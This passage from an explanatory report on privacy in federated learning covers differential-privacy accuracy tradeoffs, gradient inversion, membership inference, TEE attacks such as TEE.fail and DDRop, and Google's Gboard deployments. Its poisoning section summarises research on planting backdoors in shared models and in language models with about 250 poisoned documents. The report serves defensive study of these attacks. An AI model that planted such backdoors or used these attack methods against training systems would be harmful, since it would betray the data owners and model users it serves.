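| Brain MRI, accuracy | 90.1% | 90% (ε = 10) | 81.6% (ε = 1) |
| Skin images, accuracy | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

In one study of tissue images, the model was more accurate at an epsilon of 2.9 than at 10, even though a lower epsilon means more noise. Differences of a few points in this literature may therefore be chance. Accuracy also depends on the method. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* reports losses of 10 to 50 points with basic Gaussian noise, and cites a more refined method that lost only 3 to 5 points on other medical images.

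A model trained with DP can lose precision even when its AUROC barely changes. Tertulino (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, simulated a federation by dividing 466,351 hospital admissions among five participants, one for each care unit, and trained a model to predict deaths. DP lowered AUROC only from 0.898 to 0.896, but the share of the model's warnings that were correct fell from 22% to 14%, while the share of deaths it predicted rose from 44% to 67%. A hospital would have to recalibrate the warning threshold before using such a model. Training with DP took 4.1 times as long, mainly because it requires per-example gradients.

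Epsilon ranged from 1.19 for the emergency department to 9.12 for the maternity unit, at a delta of 0.00001. These values describe the protection for one row of training data. Some patients had several admissions, and Tertulino added synthetic rows built from real ones, so the guarantee for a whole patient is weaker than the guarantee for a row.

DP reduces accuracy much more when each participant has few records. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to predict HIV risk from questionnaires collected in 13 European cities, with only 59 to 127 people in each city's training set. The privacy guarantee applied to one person's record, and delta was again 0.00001. AUROC was 0.628 without DP, 0.553 at an epsilon of 8 and 0.524 at an epsilon of 4. Cities training alone without DP averaged 0.565, so federated training had lost its advantage at an epsilon of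 8. The three hospitals in the running example, with 100 to 200 records each, should expect a similar loss of accuracy.

Poor tuning can lower accuracy, and the loss can be mistaken for an effect of differential privacy. An earlier version of the HIV study reported near-chance accuracy for every private model. When Rahman and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2 with the same noise, AUROC rose from 0.534 to 0.650. However, that run had an epsilon of 92.9, which is far too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

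### Why rare groups and small participants lose most

Suppose a batch has 990 records from a common group and 10 from a rare one. The model already fits the common group well, so each common record has a gradient of length 1, while each rare record has a gradient of length 5. Clipping every gradient to a maximum length of 1 cuts the rare group's share of the total length from about 5% to 1%. The noise added afterward is the same size for both groups, so it obscures the contribution of 10 records far more easily than that of 990.

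*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reports this effect in several kinds of data, and *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives it for a simple network. To measure how rarity affects learning, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At 13 or below, the model learned none of them. The test used only 30 facts, so the thresholds won't carry over to a large dataset, but a model trained with differential privacy has the same difficulty learning about a rare disease.

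At the same noise level, small participants get weaker privacy guarantees because a batch of fixed size is a larger fraction of a small dataset, so each record is used more often. With σ at 0.8, the HIV study's accounting gives an epsilon of 92.9 for a city with 59 records, 20.4 for one with 1,000 and 5.2 for one with 10,000. Lowering the smallest city's epsilon to 8 would require a σ of about 4.4. The federation must either give its smallest member a weaker guarantee or add noise that makes the model less accurate for everyone.

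It's less clear how often DP widens gaps between patients in practice. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five medical studies that examined DP's effect on fairness. In the HIV study, the share of cases detected differed between the best and worst cities by 0.47 without DP and 0.48 with it, but each city had few cases and the noise was too weak to affect overall accuracy. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* cites a 2023 finding that the disparity can disappear when researchers tune the training settings specifically for DP.

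### The dispute over large epsilon values

Many of the more accurate models above have an epsilon of 8 or more, where the theory promises little. An attacker's advantage is the share of training records they correctly identify minus the share of other records they wrongly accuse. DP limits it to

(*e*<sup>ε</sup> − 1 + 2δ) / (*e*<sup>ε</sup> + 1)

Differential privacy limits an attacker's advantage in membership inference to 0.46 at an epsilon of 1, 0.96 at 4 and 0.9993 at 8, where 1 means a perfect attack. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested attacks on models with various epsilons and warned against taking the practical benefits of a large epsilon for granted.

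Defenders reply that the bound assumes an unrealistically well-informed attacker. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) models an attacker who knows what the data looks like in general but isn't certain of any record. That uncertainty makes a single person harder to detect. Noor and colleagues' results fit this argument. At epsilons of 3, 5 and 8, they extracted none of the planted secrets, even those that appeared 50 times, and their membership test did no better than chance.

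But an attack may fail only because it is weak. In the HIV study, the attack scored an AUROC of only 0.559 even against a model with no protection. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on the same private models at an epsilon of 8. The simpler attack averaged 0.51 to 0.55, depending on the type of data, and the stronger one averaged 0.73 to 0.78.

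Those stronger results also need caution. At an epsilon of 0.1, the formula limits the attacker's advantage to about 0.05, and therefore the AUROC to about 0.55, but Marek and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.64. Either the private training was faulty or the attack detected something other than leakage from the model, such as a difference between the two sets of records.

A model trained with an epsilon of 8 is probably much safer than one trained without DP, but the evidence comes from the attacks people have tried. A hospital can't rely on that evidence if it needs protection against future attackers, or against someone who already knows most of the records.

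### Does public pretraining undermine the claim?

"Public" data scraped from the web can include leaked records and personal details that nobody meant to publish. *Position* (2022) criticizes private learning that starts from web-trained models, arguing that calling the resulting models private could mislead people and damage trust in differential privacy. Sinha and colleagues make a similar point in favor of VaultGemma, since private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model has already memorized.

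The proof for the fine-tuning data still holds, provided the public model was chosen and trained without that data. If a patient's note was also in the web data, DP covers only its use in fine-tuning. Checking for exact copies may not remove the practical risk. Marek and colleagues found that their stronger attack did about as well on new passages from a source used in pretraining (0.77) as on passages that were in the pretraining data (0.76), although the doubts about that attack also apply here.

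*Position* also questions whether benchmarks resemble sensitive data. A model may do well after private fine-tuning because it learned the task from the web. The GPT-J experiment partly supports this concern. At an epsilon of 8, fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims by 1.4 points on science topics, which the web data partly covered, and lowered it by 1.3 points on the new AI topics. Hospital notes may be more like the new AI topics.

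Covering both stages with DP is possible but for now greatly reduces accuracy, as VaultGemma's 48% on the news task shows. For most hospitals, a public model with private fine-tuning is more practical, as long as they say that the guarantee covers only their own records. If the public model is too large for their own computers, they may have to send those records to another company, which *Position* counts as a privacy loss in itself.

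### Choosing an epsilon

A hospital can use these studies to rule out plans that won't work, such as an epsilon of 1 with a few hundred records, but not to choose the right epsilon. Accuracy curves show how much accuracy drops at each level of privacy on one dataset, but how much risk patients should bear depends on how sensitive the records are, who can query the model and what good it will do. Doctors also can't determine from an average AUROC how many extra missed cases are acceptable.

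Each trial of an epsilon on the real records reveals something about them. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* notes that tuning directly on private models increases the effective epsilon, and the HIV study's privacy accounting leaves out the search for a learning rate. The hospitals would do better to tune on public or synthetic records first, agree on the epsilon and the lowest acceptable accuracy, and then use the patients' data for as few runs as possible.

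## What attack experiments show about each defense

An epsilon limits what an attacker could learn in the worst case, but a hospital also needs to know what attackers can do with today's methods. Researchers find out by attacking training software and hardware that they control. Most successful attacks start from a position that the defense doesn't cover, such as the coordinator's end of a TLS connection. The attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) are more troubling because some defeat the protection that customers buy the hardware for.

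### Rebuilding records from updates

In a reconstruction attack, or gradient inversion, the attacker uses a participant's update to reconstruct the training records it was computed from. The attacker is usually a curious coordinator. Mutual TLS can't stop this attack, because the coordinator is the intended recipient and has to decrypt the update to use it.

Suppose a model multiplies each of two measurements by a weight, then adds the results and a bias. The gradient for each weight is the model's error times the corresponding measurement, and the gradient for the bias is the error itself. For a patient with measurements (3, 5) and an error of 2, the hospital sends (6, 10) for the weights and 2 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (3, 5), the patient's exact measurements.

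If the batch also includes a second patient with measurements (1, 4) and an error of −1, the hospital sends the sums, (5, 6) and 1. The same division now gives (5, 6), which belongs to neither patient, so larger batches make reconstruction harder. But a real model has thousands of such units, and each responds to different records. If a unit responded to only one patient, the attacker can recover that patient's measurements and subtract that patient's contribution from the other sums, which may expose another patient.

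*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses this kind of step-by-step removal, an idea from codes that restore lost data. The attacker sees the gradient from one batch in one round and doesn't interfere with training. The attack recovered 94 to 100% of the photos in ImageNet batches of up to 128. Earlier single-round attacks recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the model. When the attacker had that control, the new attack recovered more than 90% at batch sizes of several hundred.

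The tests also covered tabular data, which resembles patient records more closely than photos do. Hospitals A and B have only 100 records each, so even a batch of all their records would be smaller than 128. Secure aggregation or a coordinator in a TEE would have hidden the individual gradients from this attacker, and noise added by each hospital would have made them inexact.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) comes close to the opposite conclusion, finding that a curious coordinator appears unlikely to reconstruct images in modern, well-optimized systems, even with one image per batch. Both results can be right because the attack methods differ. In the 2025 paper, the attacker starts with a meaningless image and adjusts it until its gradient resembles the real one, while Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi solve for the records directly. Direct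 methods usually need a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, and may fail on models without a suitable one.

The adjustment method also gets weaker as conditions become more realistic. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that it did worse with larger batches, higher-resolution images and better-trained models. Doubling the resolution weakened the attack more than doubling the batch size. A hospital with high-resolution scans is therefore less exposed to this method than one with small images, and its most exposed updates are those from early in training.

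Federated averaging may help as well, because the coordinator has access to the model only before and after many local steps. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as surprisingly useful for privacy. But the privacy benefit is a side effect of a method designed to save communication, and there is no proven limit on what a better attack could recover.

Text is harder to reconstruct than images because an attacker can't adjust a word slightly. In *MineGrad* (2026), a server attacked the LoRA updates of 100 users who were fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa. With LoRA matrices of rank 4 (a measure of their size), the attack recovered four tokens from the gradients of each encoder layer. Larger matrices leaked more, while longer texts were harder to reconstruct. Earlier attacks did worst on long texts and larger batches, which is where *SOMP* (2026) reports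 its biggest improvements over them.

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. *TIGER* (2026) notes that some older attacks fail when participants add noise to their updates or round them to fewer bits. These failures may therefore lead people to underestimate the risk.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) shows that a participant, not just the coordinator, can recover other participants' text from changes in the shared model. Those changes combine the effects of everyone's text in the round. Earlier methods stop working once the number of tokens reaches the width of the model's internal representation of a word, which is 768 for the basic version of BERT. Three hospitals that each contributed ten notes of 50 tokens would together contribute 1,500 tokens, well past that limit.

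Under these conditions, the older attacks recovered no exact sentences. The new attack recovered some, and subtracting those let it find more. Secure aggregation and a TEE wouldn't have stopped it, because every participant receives the combined model. Differential privacy (DP) would limit the leak if the coordinator added noise to each round's total. More participants would also help, since the amount of mixing was the main obstacle to the attack in the experiments.

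A dishonest coordinator can also alter the model so that the updates reveal more. *ARES* (2026) describes an earlier attack on secure aggregation, LOKI, in which the coordinator gives each participant a different version of the model. This keeps their contributions separate even after summing. Attestation of the coordinator's code would expose the change. The hospitals would also detect it if they compared signed hashes of each round's model before they trained.

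### Attacks on the finished model

Once training ends, an attacker may need only permission to query the model. A TEE can't prevent this kind of attack, because the approved program is meant to release the model.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Models usually fit the records they trained on slightly better than other records. Suppose a model gives a patient's true diagnosis a probability of 97%, while similar models trained without that patient give it about 70%. The gap suggests that the patient's record was in the training data. If everyone in that data had cancer, the attacker has learned that the patient had cancer too.

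Large language models are difficult targets for membership inference because each training passage has little influence on them. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used many comparison models to make the attack as strong as possible. Its AUROC still stayed below 0.7 (guessing scores 0.5) in practical settings. A small hospital model trained on each record many times could be more exposed.

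An attack's usefulness also depends on how many of the people it tests weren't in the data. Suppose an attack correctly flags 10% of the 400 patients in the hospitals' data and wrongly flags 1% of the region's other 39,600 patients. It flags 436 people, of whom only 40 were in the data. The same attack would be much more useful to an attacker who had already narrowed the search to two or three people.

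Extraction attacks go further and recover the training text itself. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) had only query access to GPT-2. They checked 1,800 of its outputs and found that about 600 were memorized passages, including some people's contact details.

DP has done well against attacks that extract training data. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted a secret number in a model's training text. They could extract it from a model trained without DP but not from models trained with it, even at epsilons far too large to give a meaningful guarantee. VaultGemma's developers gave their model, which was trained with DP, the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorization, while Google's similar tests had found some in Gemma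 models trained without DP.

Results on membership inference are less reassuring than those on extraction. The stronger attack by Marek and colleagues appeared to succeed even at an epsilon of 8, though its results are open to doubt. The two kinds of attack plausibly differ because extraction requires the model to retain a whole passage, while membership inference needs only a faint trace of it. A hospital that mainly worries about a model repeating patient notes can therefore tolerate a larger epsilon than one that has to hide who its patients were.

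### Poisoning by a member with a valid certificate

Mutual TLS and signed artifacts don't block a dishonest participant's updates, because that participant has a valid certificate, a secure TLS connection and correct signatures. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody can audit or clean the participants' private data, which gives a dishonest participant an opportunity to alter it.

The worst outcome is usually a backdoor that only the attacker's chosen inputs trigger. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that one participant could plant a backdoor in a single round. The shared model then gave the attacker's chosen answer on every trigger input tested and still performed well on its normal task.

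An attacker can plant a backdoor through bad training data alone, without manipulating an update. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors planted in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the training took place in one organization. If the result holds for federations, adding honest members will dilute the poison less than one would expect.

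Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. A simple version takes the median for each weight. In the first section, machines A and B sent (2, −1) and (4, 3), and a dishonest machine C reversed the average by sending (−12, −5). The medians are 2 and −1, so the first weight moves in the right direction but the second still moves in the wrong one. With three participants, C can place each median anywhere between A's number and B's. C would have much less room to shift the medians in a large federation, provided most members are honest.

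Robust rules can also exclude honest hospitals. A children's hospital among general hospitals would send unusual updates because its patients are unusual, and those updates would have little effect on the median. This adds to the disadvantage that clipping and noise already impose on rare groups.

Robust aggregation also conflicts with secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates that the coordinator has to compare to find a median. In the example, the coordinator would see only the total, (−6, −3), and couldn't tell that C was responsible. One compromise is to sum updates secretly within small groups and take the median of the group totals, but three hospitals are too few for this. A coordinator in a TEE can compare the individual updates without showing them to its owner, although the hospitals' privacy then depends on the TEE.

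Clipping works with either kind of aggregation if something enforces it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) found that clipping with a little noise stopped the backdoors it tested without hurting the model's accuracy. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) then showed that backdoors using rare inputs, which honest participants hardly ever train on, could survive clipping and several other defenses.

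An attacker can also spread a large change over many rounds. Suppose the coordinator clips each hospital's whole update to a length of 2.5, averages three updates and uses a learning rate of 0.1. One dishonest hospital can then move the weights by at most 0.083 per round. If it pushes in the same direction for 100 rounds and the other hospitals' updates don't counteract it, it moves the weights by 8.3, which is large compared with their starting value of 1 in the example.

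Enough noise would hide even that push, but it would hide an honest hospital's contributions equally well. With σ at 20, the attacker's contributions over 100 rounds add up to a vector of length 250, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 500.

### TEE.fail and other physical attacks

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that an attacker with access to the server room and control of the operating system can defeat current TEEs. The attack uses a device called an interposer, placed between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. A hobbyist could assemble the equipment, which cost less than $1,000 secondhand, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

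The attack exploits a tradeoff in how server processors encrypt memory. They encrypt the same data at the same address the same way each time, which makes it practical to protect very large memories. An observer can't read the data directly but can recognize when it repeats. Chuang and colleagues used these repeats to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with the highest trust status. With one of these keys, an attacker can sign a valid report for software that runs without protection.

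The stolen keys also undermined confidential GPUs. The team presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as its own, then ran two applications, one of them a language-model interface, outside any TEE. Both passed the checks. A hospital that relied on those checks would send its data to what it believed was a confidential GPU, and the operator could read all of it.

Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine (VM) on AMD's Zen 5 processors. An AMD feature hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an attacker with physical access can still read the encrypted data on the wires to memory. Stolen private keys also make most relay attacks on attested TLS possible.

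Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network in which every validating machine holds the same master key. They could obtain the key for the whole network by breaking into one enclave. A federation that runs several TEEs should give each its own key, so that one compromised server doesn't expose the others.

TEE.fail followed two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. WireTap observes memory traffic (SecurityWeek), and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports how long it took to extract a key. Battering RAM interferes with the traffic, using a module that costs less than 50 euros according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. Both attacks require the older DDR4 memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) extended active interference to DDR5, which current servers use.

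| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed memory that SGX protects; also broke SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 | Forged TDX attestation and read a protected VM's memory |

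DDRop's cost excludes labor and the research behind it, but the team has published the designs. Someone has to visit the server once, for a few minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The team put a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original state, so the victim had no sign of the attack.

### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel (2025) says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access, a limit it published in 2021. It therefore didn't plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD considers physical attacks out of scope and plans no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*,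 2025).

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that enclaves are supposed to guard against exactly this kind of physical access. For customers, he has the better argument, because sellers promote confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, whose staff can touch the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during shipment and access under a legal order as threats. Intel's position is at least clear in the technical documents, and enclaves still give a hospital useful protection against a remote administrator or another customer's malware.

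Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't repair the encryption by updating the processor's internal code. Intel recommends a stronger integrity mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode would have prevented DDRop from reading a victim's memory, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the measurement of a VM they ran themselves.

The most practical response is to check where the machine is. Intel says an owner can prove during attestation which machines it controls. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users approve individual processors in locations they trust. Either check would keep out an attacker's own server that uses a stolen key, but wouldn't help if a technician attacks an approved server at a trusted location.

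Manufacturers sometimes fix flaws they consider out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD announced firmware fixes for another attack that needs physical access, while maintaining that it fell outside the threat model. The flaw could let an attacker run code on the security processor.

### Attacks that need only software

A malicious cloud operator can do some of this remotely. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) took control of a host's software and watched which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine used. They couldn't read the memory, but the pattern of access revealed users' prompts as a language model's tokenizer looked up each word. The attack worked on all three generations of Intel processors they tested. Confidential GPUs didn't help, because the leak occurs on the main processor before the GPU receives anything.

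Training programs also tokenize text, so hospital notes could leak in the same way. A hospital could tokenize its notes on its own premises and encrypt the result before sending it. Hornetz and colleagues instead built a tokenizer whose memory use doesn't depend on the text, and they consider the slowdown acceptable. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) also says that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak, which leaves prevention to the application developer. AMD's *TDXRay* classifies the techniques as known behavior outside AMD's threat model.

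On AMD hardware, researchers have repeatedly attacked the step that sets up SEV-SNP, the protection for VMs. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack disclosed in April 2026. Malicious startup firmware misdirects the security processor's memory traffic, so the table that records who owns each page of memory is never filled in correctly. The machine still reports that SEV-SNP started normally. The operator can then read and change a VM's memory or forge its attestation. The attack succeeded every time. AMD issued firmware updates for three generations of processors.

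Mior, the attestation attack mentioned earlier, achieves a similar result by sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that the processor's startup checks still pass. The two attacks suggest that the weakness is letting an untrusted operator configure the routing, and that closing one path may leave others open.

Other attacks expose smaller pieces of data. *SKYFALL* samples leftover data from a processor's cache and can recover parts of a confidential VM's state, partly through gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier attacks. StackWarp corrupts the execution of a confidential VM. Its discoverers say this can lead to stolen keys and passwords, but SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated StackWarp as low severity.

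Fixes often exist before the public hears of the problem. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, published in June 2026, covers a flaw that could make a VM lose recent changes to its memory. AMD had released fixes to computer manufacturers in November and December 2025 for its standard server processors, and by April 2026 for the embedded versions. A cloud customer still depends on the manufacturer to pass on the update and the provider to install it. The hospitals should therefore set a minimum firmware version in their attestation checks and raise it after each such announcement.

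### How far laboratory results carry over

A successful experiment shows that an attack is possible under the conditions tested, which often favor the attacker. The researchers choose the model, know the software and can try again after a failure. In the strongest reconstruction result, the attacker gets an exact gradient from a single batch, which a federation that takes many local steps and uses secure aggregation doesn't expose. But a determined attacker may be able to do more than a published attack shows, and several of the attacks above succeeded where earlier work had suggested that the data was safe.

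The cost of equipment is also a poor guide to how likely an attack is. A $159 interposer is useless without access to the right server, and getting that access through a bribe or a forged work order may cost far more than the parts. Chuang and colleagues' work is most alarming for open networks, which accept any machine with a valid attestation, because there the attacker already owns the server.

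The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful attacker would leave little evidence. A coordinator can reconstruct records on its own computer long after a round ends, and the hospital's logs would not show it. Nobody can use the number of reported cases to estimate how often such attacks happen.

Most confirmed attacks on training systems have been much simpler than those in experiments. The criminals who took over Ray clusters exploited services that required no credentials, so they did not need a stolen attestation key or a way to invert gradients. A federation with a small security team should require credentials on such services before it spends money on defenses against interposers.

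## What deployed systems show

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android phones, is the best-documented case of federated learning with differential privacy (DP) in everyday use. Google has published the epsilons of Gboard's models and, since 2025, much of the server software that processes people's data. Few other organizations have published comparable detail. Outsiders who examined deployed systems have found serious mistakes.

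### Gboard from 2017 to 2024

Google first tried federated learning in Gboard in 2017, to train models that suggest the next word. It had no formal limit at that stage on what a finished model could reveal about its training data.

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes how Google added differential privacy (DP) to the training of its on-device language models. In 2020, Google began clipping updates and adding noise when training its Spanish model in Spain, but the formal guarantee was weak. In 2022, it trained the Spanish model with DP-FTRL, which doesn't need a random sample of phones, and announced an epsilon of 8.9 at a delta of 10<sup>−10</sup>. Google says this was the first production neural network trained directly on user data to have an announced DP guarantee.

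By February 2024, Google had launched more than 30 Gboard language models trained with differential privacy, in at least seven languages and 15 countries. Their epsilons ranged from 0.994 to 13.69 at the same delta. The lowest was for Brazilian Portuguese, which has a very large population of users. More than 12,000 phones took part in each training round, about twice the usual number, and each phone took part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Spain has fewer users, but Google lowered the Spanish model's epsilon from 5.37 to 3.42 just by switching to a version of DP-FTRL that spreads noise across rounds more efficiently.

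An epsilon of 13.69 allows one device's data to raise an attacker's odds by a factor of about 880,000, but because delta is tiny, an increase that large is extremely unlikely. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that ρ was at most 1.86 for these models, so the average privacy loss corresponds to a factor of at most about six.

In live tests, Gboard's private models did about as well as earlier models without DP, or clearly better than the simpler models they replaced. These results are much better than VaultGemma's, probably because Gboard's models are tiny and it has millions of users. Google also trained the models first on public web text, which the DP guarantee doesn't cover.

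Users still had to trust Google's server to add the noise, and only two of the models, Spanish in Spain and English in the United States, also used secure aggregation. For another Android feature, which predicts how much text a user wants to select, Google had the phones add noise themselves. Daly and colleagues concede that this noise was too small to give a meaningful formal privacy guarantee, so Google relied on tests of whether the model had memorized planted secrets.

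### How confidential federated computations work

Google's remedy is a system it calls confidential federated computations, in which a phone encrypts its data so that only approved programs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can read it. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, describe the first version used in Gboard:

1. Google publishes the source code of the programs that will process the data. It also writes an access policy, which lists the approved programs and the steps they may carry out, and records signatures for the policy and the software in Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
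2. The phone fetches an encryption key from the ledger, a key-management program that itself runs in a TEE. Before using the key, the phone checks the ledger's attestation and confirms that the log contains both the ledger's software and the policy.
3. The phone encrypts its data, attaches the policy and uploads both. Google's servers can store the data but can't read it.
4. A processing program starts in another TEE and asks the ledger for the decryption key. The ledger checks the program's attestation and releases the key only if the policy allows that program.
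5. The program limits how much each phone can contribute, combines the data and adds noise. Only the noisy result leaves the TEE unencrypted.

The phone checks only the ledger, which checks everything else, so the phone can upload its data and disconnect even if processing starts days later.

The ledger also counts how often each program has used the data. Without that count, Google could run the same analysis a hundred times with fresh noise and average out the noise. Restarting the ledger to erase the count wouldn't help, because the ledger stores the decryption keys with the count and a restart would erase both. Google runs copies of the ledger on several machines so that an ordinary crash doesn't erase them.

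The log prevents Google from quietly giving one user a looser policy than everyone else gets, because the phone uploads data only under a policy that is in the log. Anyone can look up an entry, find the matching source code and build the program to see whether it has the same hash.

All of this depends on the trusted execution environments (TEEs). *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) says that its version of the system doesn't yet protect against side channels such as the length of encrypted data, program timing and memory access patterns. It also assumes that the chip manufacturer isn't colluding with Google.

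### Counting new words and sorting recordings

The first two deployments computed statistics rather than training a model. Google's 2025 word-discovery project aimed to find new words that many people type, across more than 900 languages, without learning rare words that might be private. Phones uploaded words missing from their dictionaries. The program counted them, added noise to each count and kept only words whose noisy count passed a threshold. A slang word uploaded by thousands of phones would pass easily, while a surname uploaded by two or three almost certainly wouldn't.

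The project found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Google's previous method took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. Its epsilon was 10 per device per day against a server with access to individual reports. The new epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week, which corresponds to a threefold change in an attacker's odds.

That epsilon of 1.1 is per week. If a phone contributed every week for a year, the yearly epsilon would be far higher, and simply adding the weekly values would give 57.

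Cheu and colleagues' deployment analyzed how people use Recorder, Google's voice-recording app. Gemma 3 4B, an already trained language model, ran inside a TEE and sorted people's transcripts by topic, but was not trained on them. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* calls this model a "data expert". Another program then counted the topics and added noise.

Google can change the instructions it gives this model without changing the public policy. Even if someone wrote an instruction to single out one person, the DP guarantee would still hold, because the model handles each upload separately and the next program limits and hides what any one upload adds to the totals. The guarantee covers a single upload rather than all of a person's uploads.

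Even choosing the settings for such an analysis can leak data. The program limits how many topics one upload can count toward, and it sets that limit near the 83rd percentile. Cheu and colleagues explain how an attacker could exploit an exact percentile to learn whether Alice's upload covers one topic or two. The attacker adds 82 fake uploads with one topic and 17 with two, which puts Alice's upload at position 83 of 100, so the 83rd percentile equals the number of topics in her upload. Google therefore uses a differentially private method to choose the limit as well.

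### Training Gboard models in TEEs

At the end of 2025, the system was still used in production mainly for analytics. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes model training as a promising next step. Google reported taking that step in September 2026, in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which describes Gboard language models trained entirely inside TEEs on AMD and Intel processors.

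The access policy now contains the whole Python training program, so an outsider can read how it clips updates and adds noise. One TEE runs the program and distributes work to other TEEs after checking their attestations. The TEEs encrypt traffic between them with the Noise protocol, an alternative to TLS.

Suppose a training run publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. The program can resume from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. If it went back to round 195, it would publish the round 200 model a second time with different noise, and the two versions together would reveal more than either alone.

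Collecting the data before training brought in many more phones. In the old system, a Japanese model trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were ever available. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but couldn't finish it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. It also removed a bias toward phones that are often plugged in or available at unpopular hours.

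With all the uploads on hand, the program can also space out each phone's turns as far as possible. These figures are for an English model after 5,000 rounds:

| | Old system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds in which one phone takes part | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between a phone's turns | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise level (σ) needed for a ρ of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system therefore needs little more than half the noise for the same guarantee. Google tested the English model on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. People typed as fast as they did with the existing model and corrected suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215.

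Google describes this as a privacy budget three times smaller. That is true of ρ but somewhat overstates the improvement, because at a delta of 10<sup>−10</sup>, Bun and Steinke's formula converts those values to epsilons of about 8.3 and 4.7. The Brazilian Portuguese model from 2024, with a ρ of 0.0144, has a far stronger guarantee on paper, but the English model adds evidence that the program really applied the noise.

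The models have at most 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Daly, Xiao and colleagues expect much larger models to need GPUs in the TEEs and faster communication between machines.

The privacy figures also don't reflect the drawback that phones now upload encrypted training examples instead of gradients. Under the usual definition, this is no longer federated learning, because the raw data leaves the device. In 2024, Google proposed a broader definition based on whether people control which programs can use their data, wherever the computation happens.

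That is a reasonable principle, but it makes privacy depend more on the hardware. An attacker who breaks the new TEEs could read what people typed, whereas breaking the old server would have exposed updates. Google also operates the servers, so its own staff are best placed to carry out a physical attack like TEE.fail. The keys expire after a set time, which limits how long uploads stay readable, but Google enforces that limit only on a best-effort basis.

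### Apple, Meta, hospitals and banks

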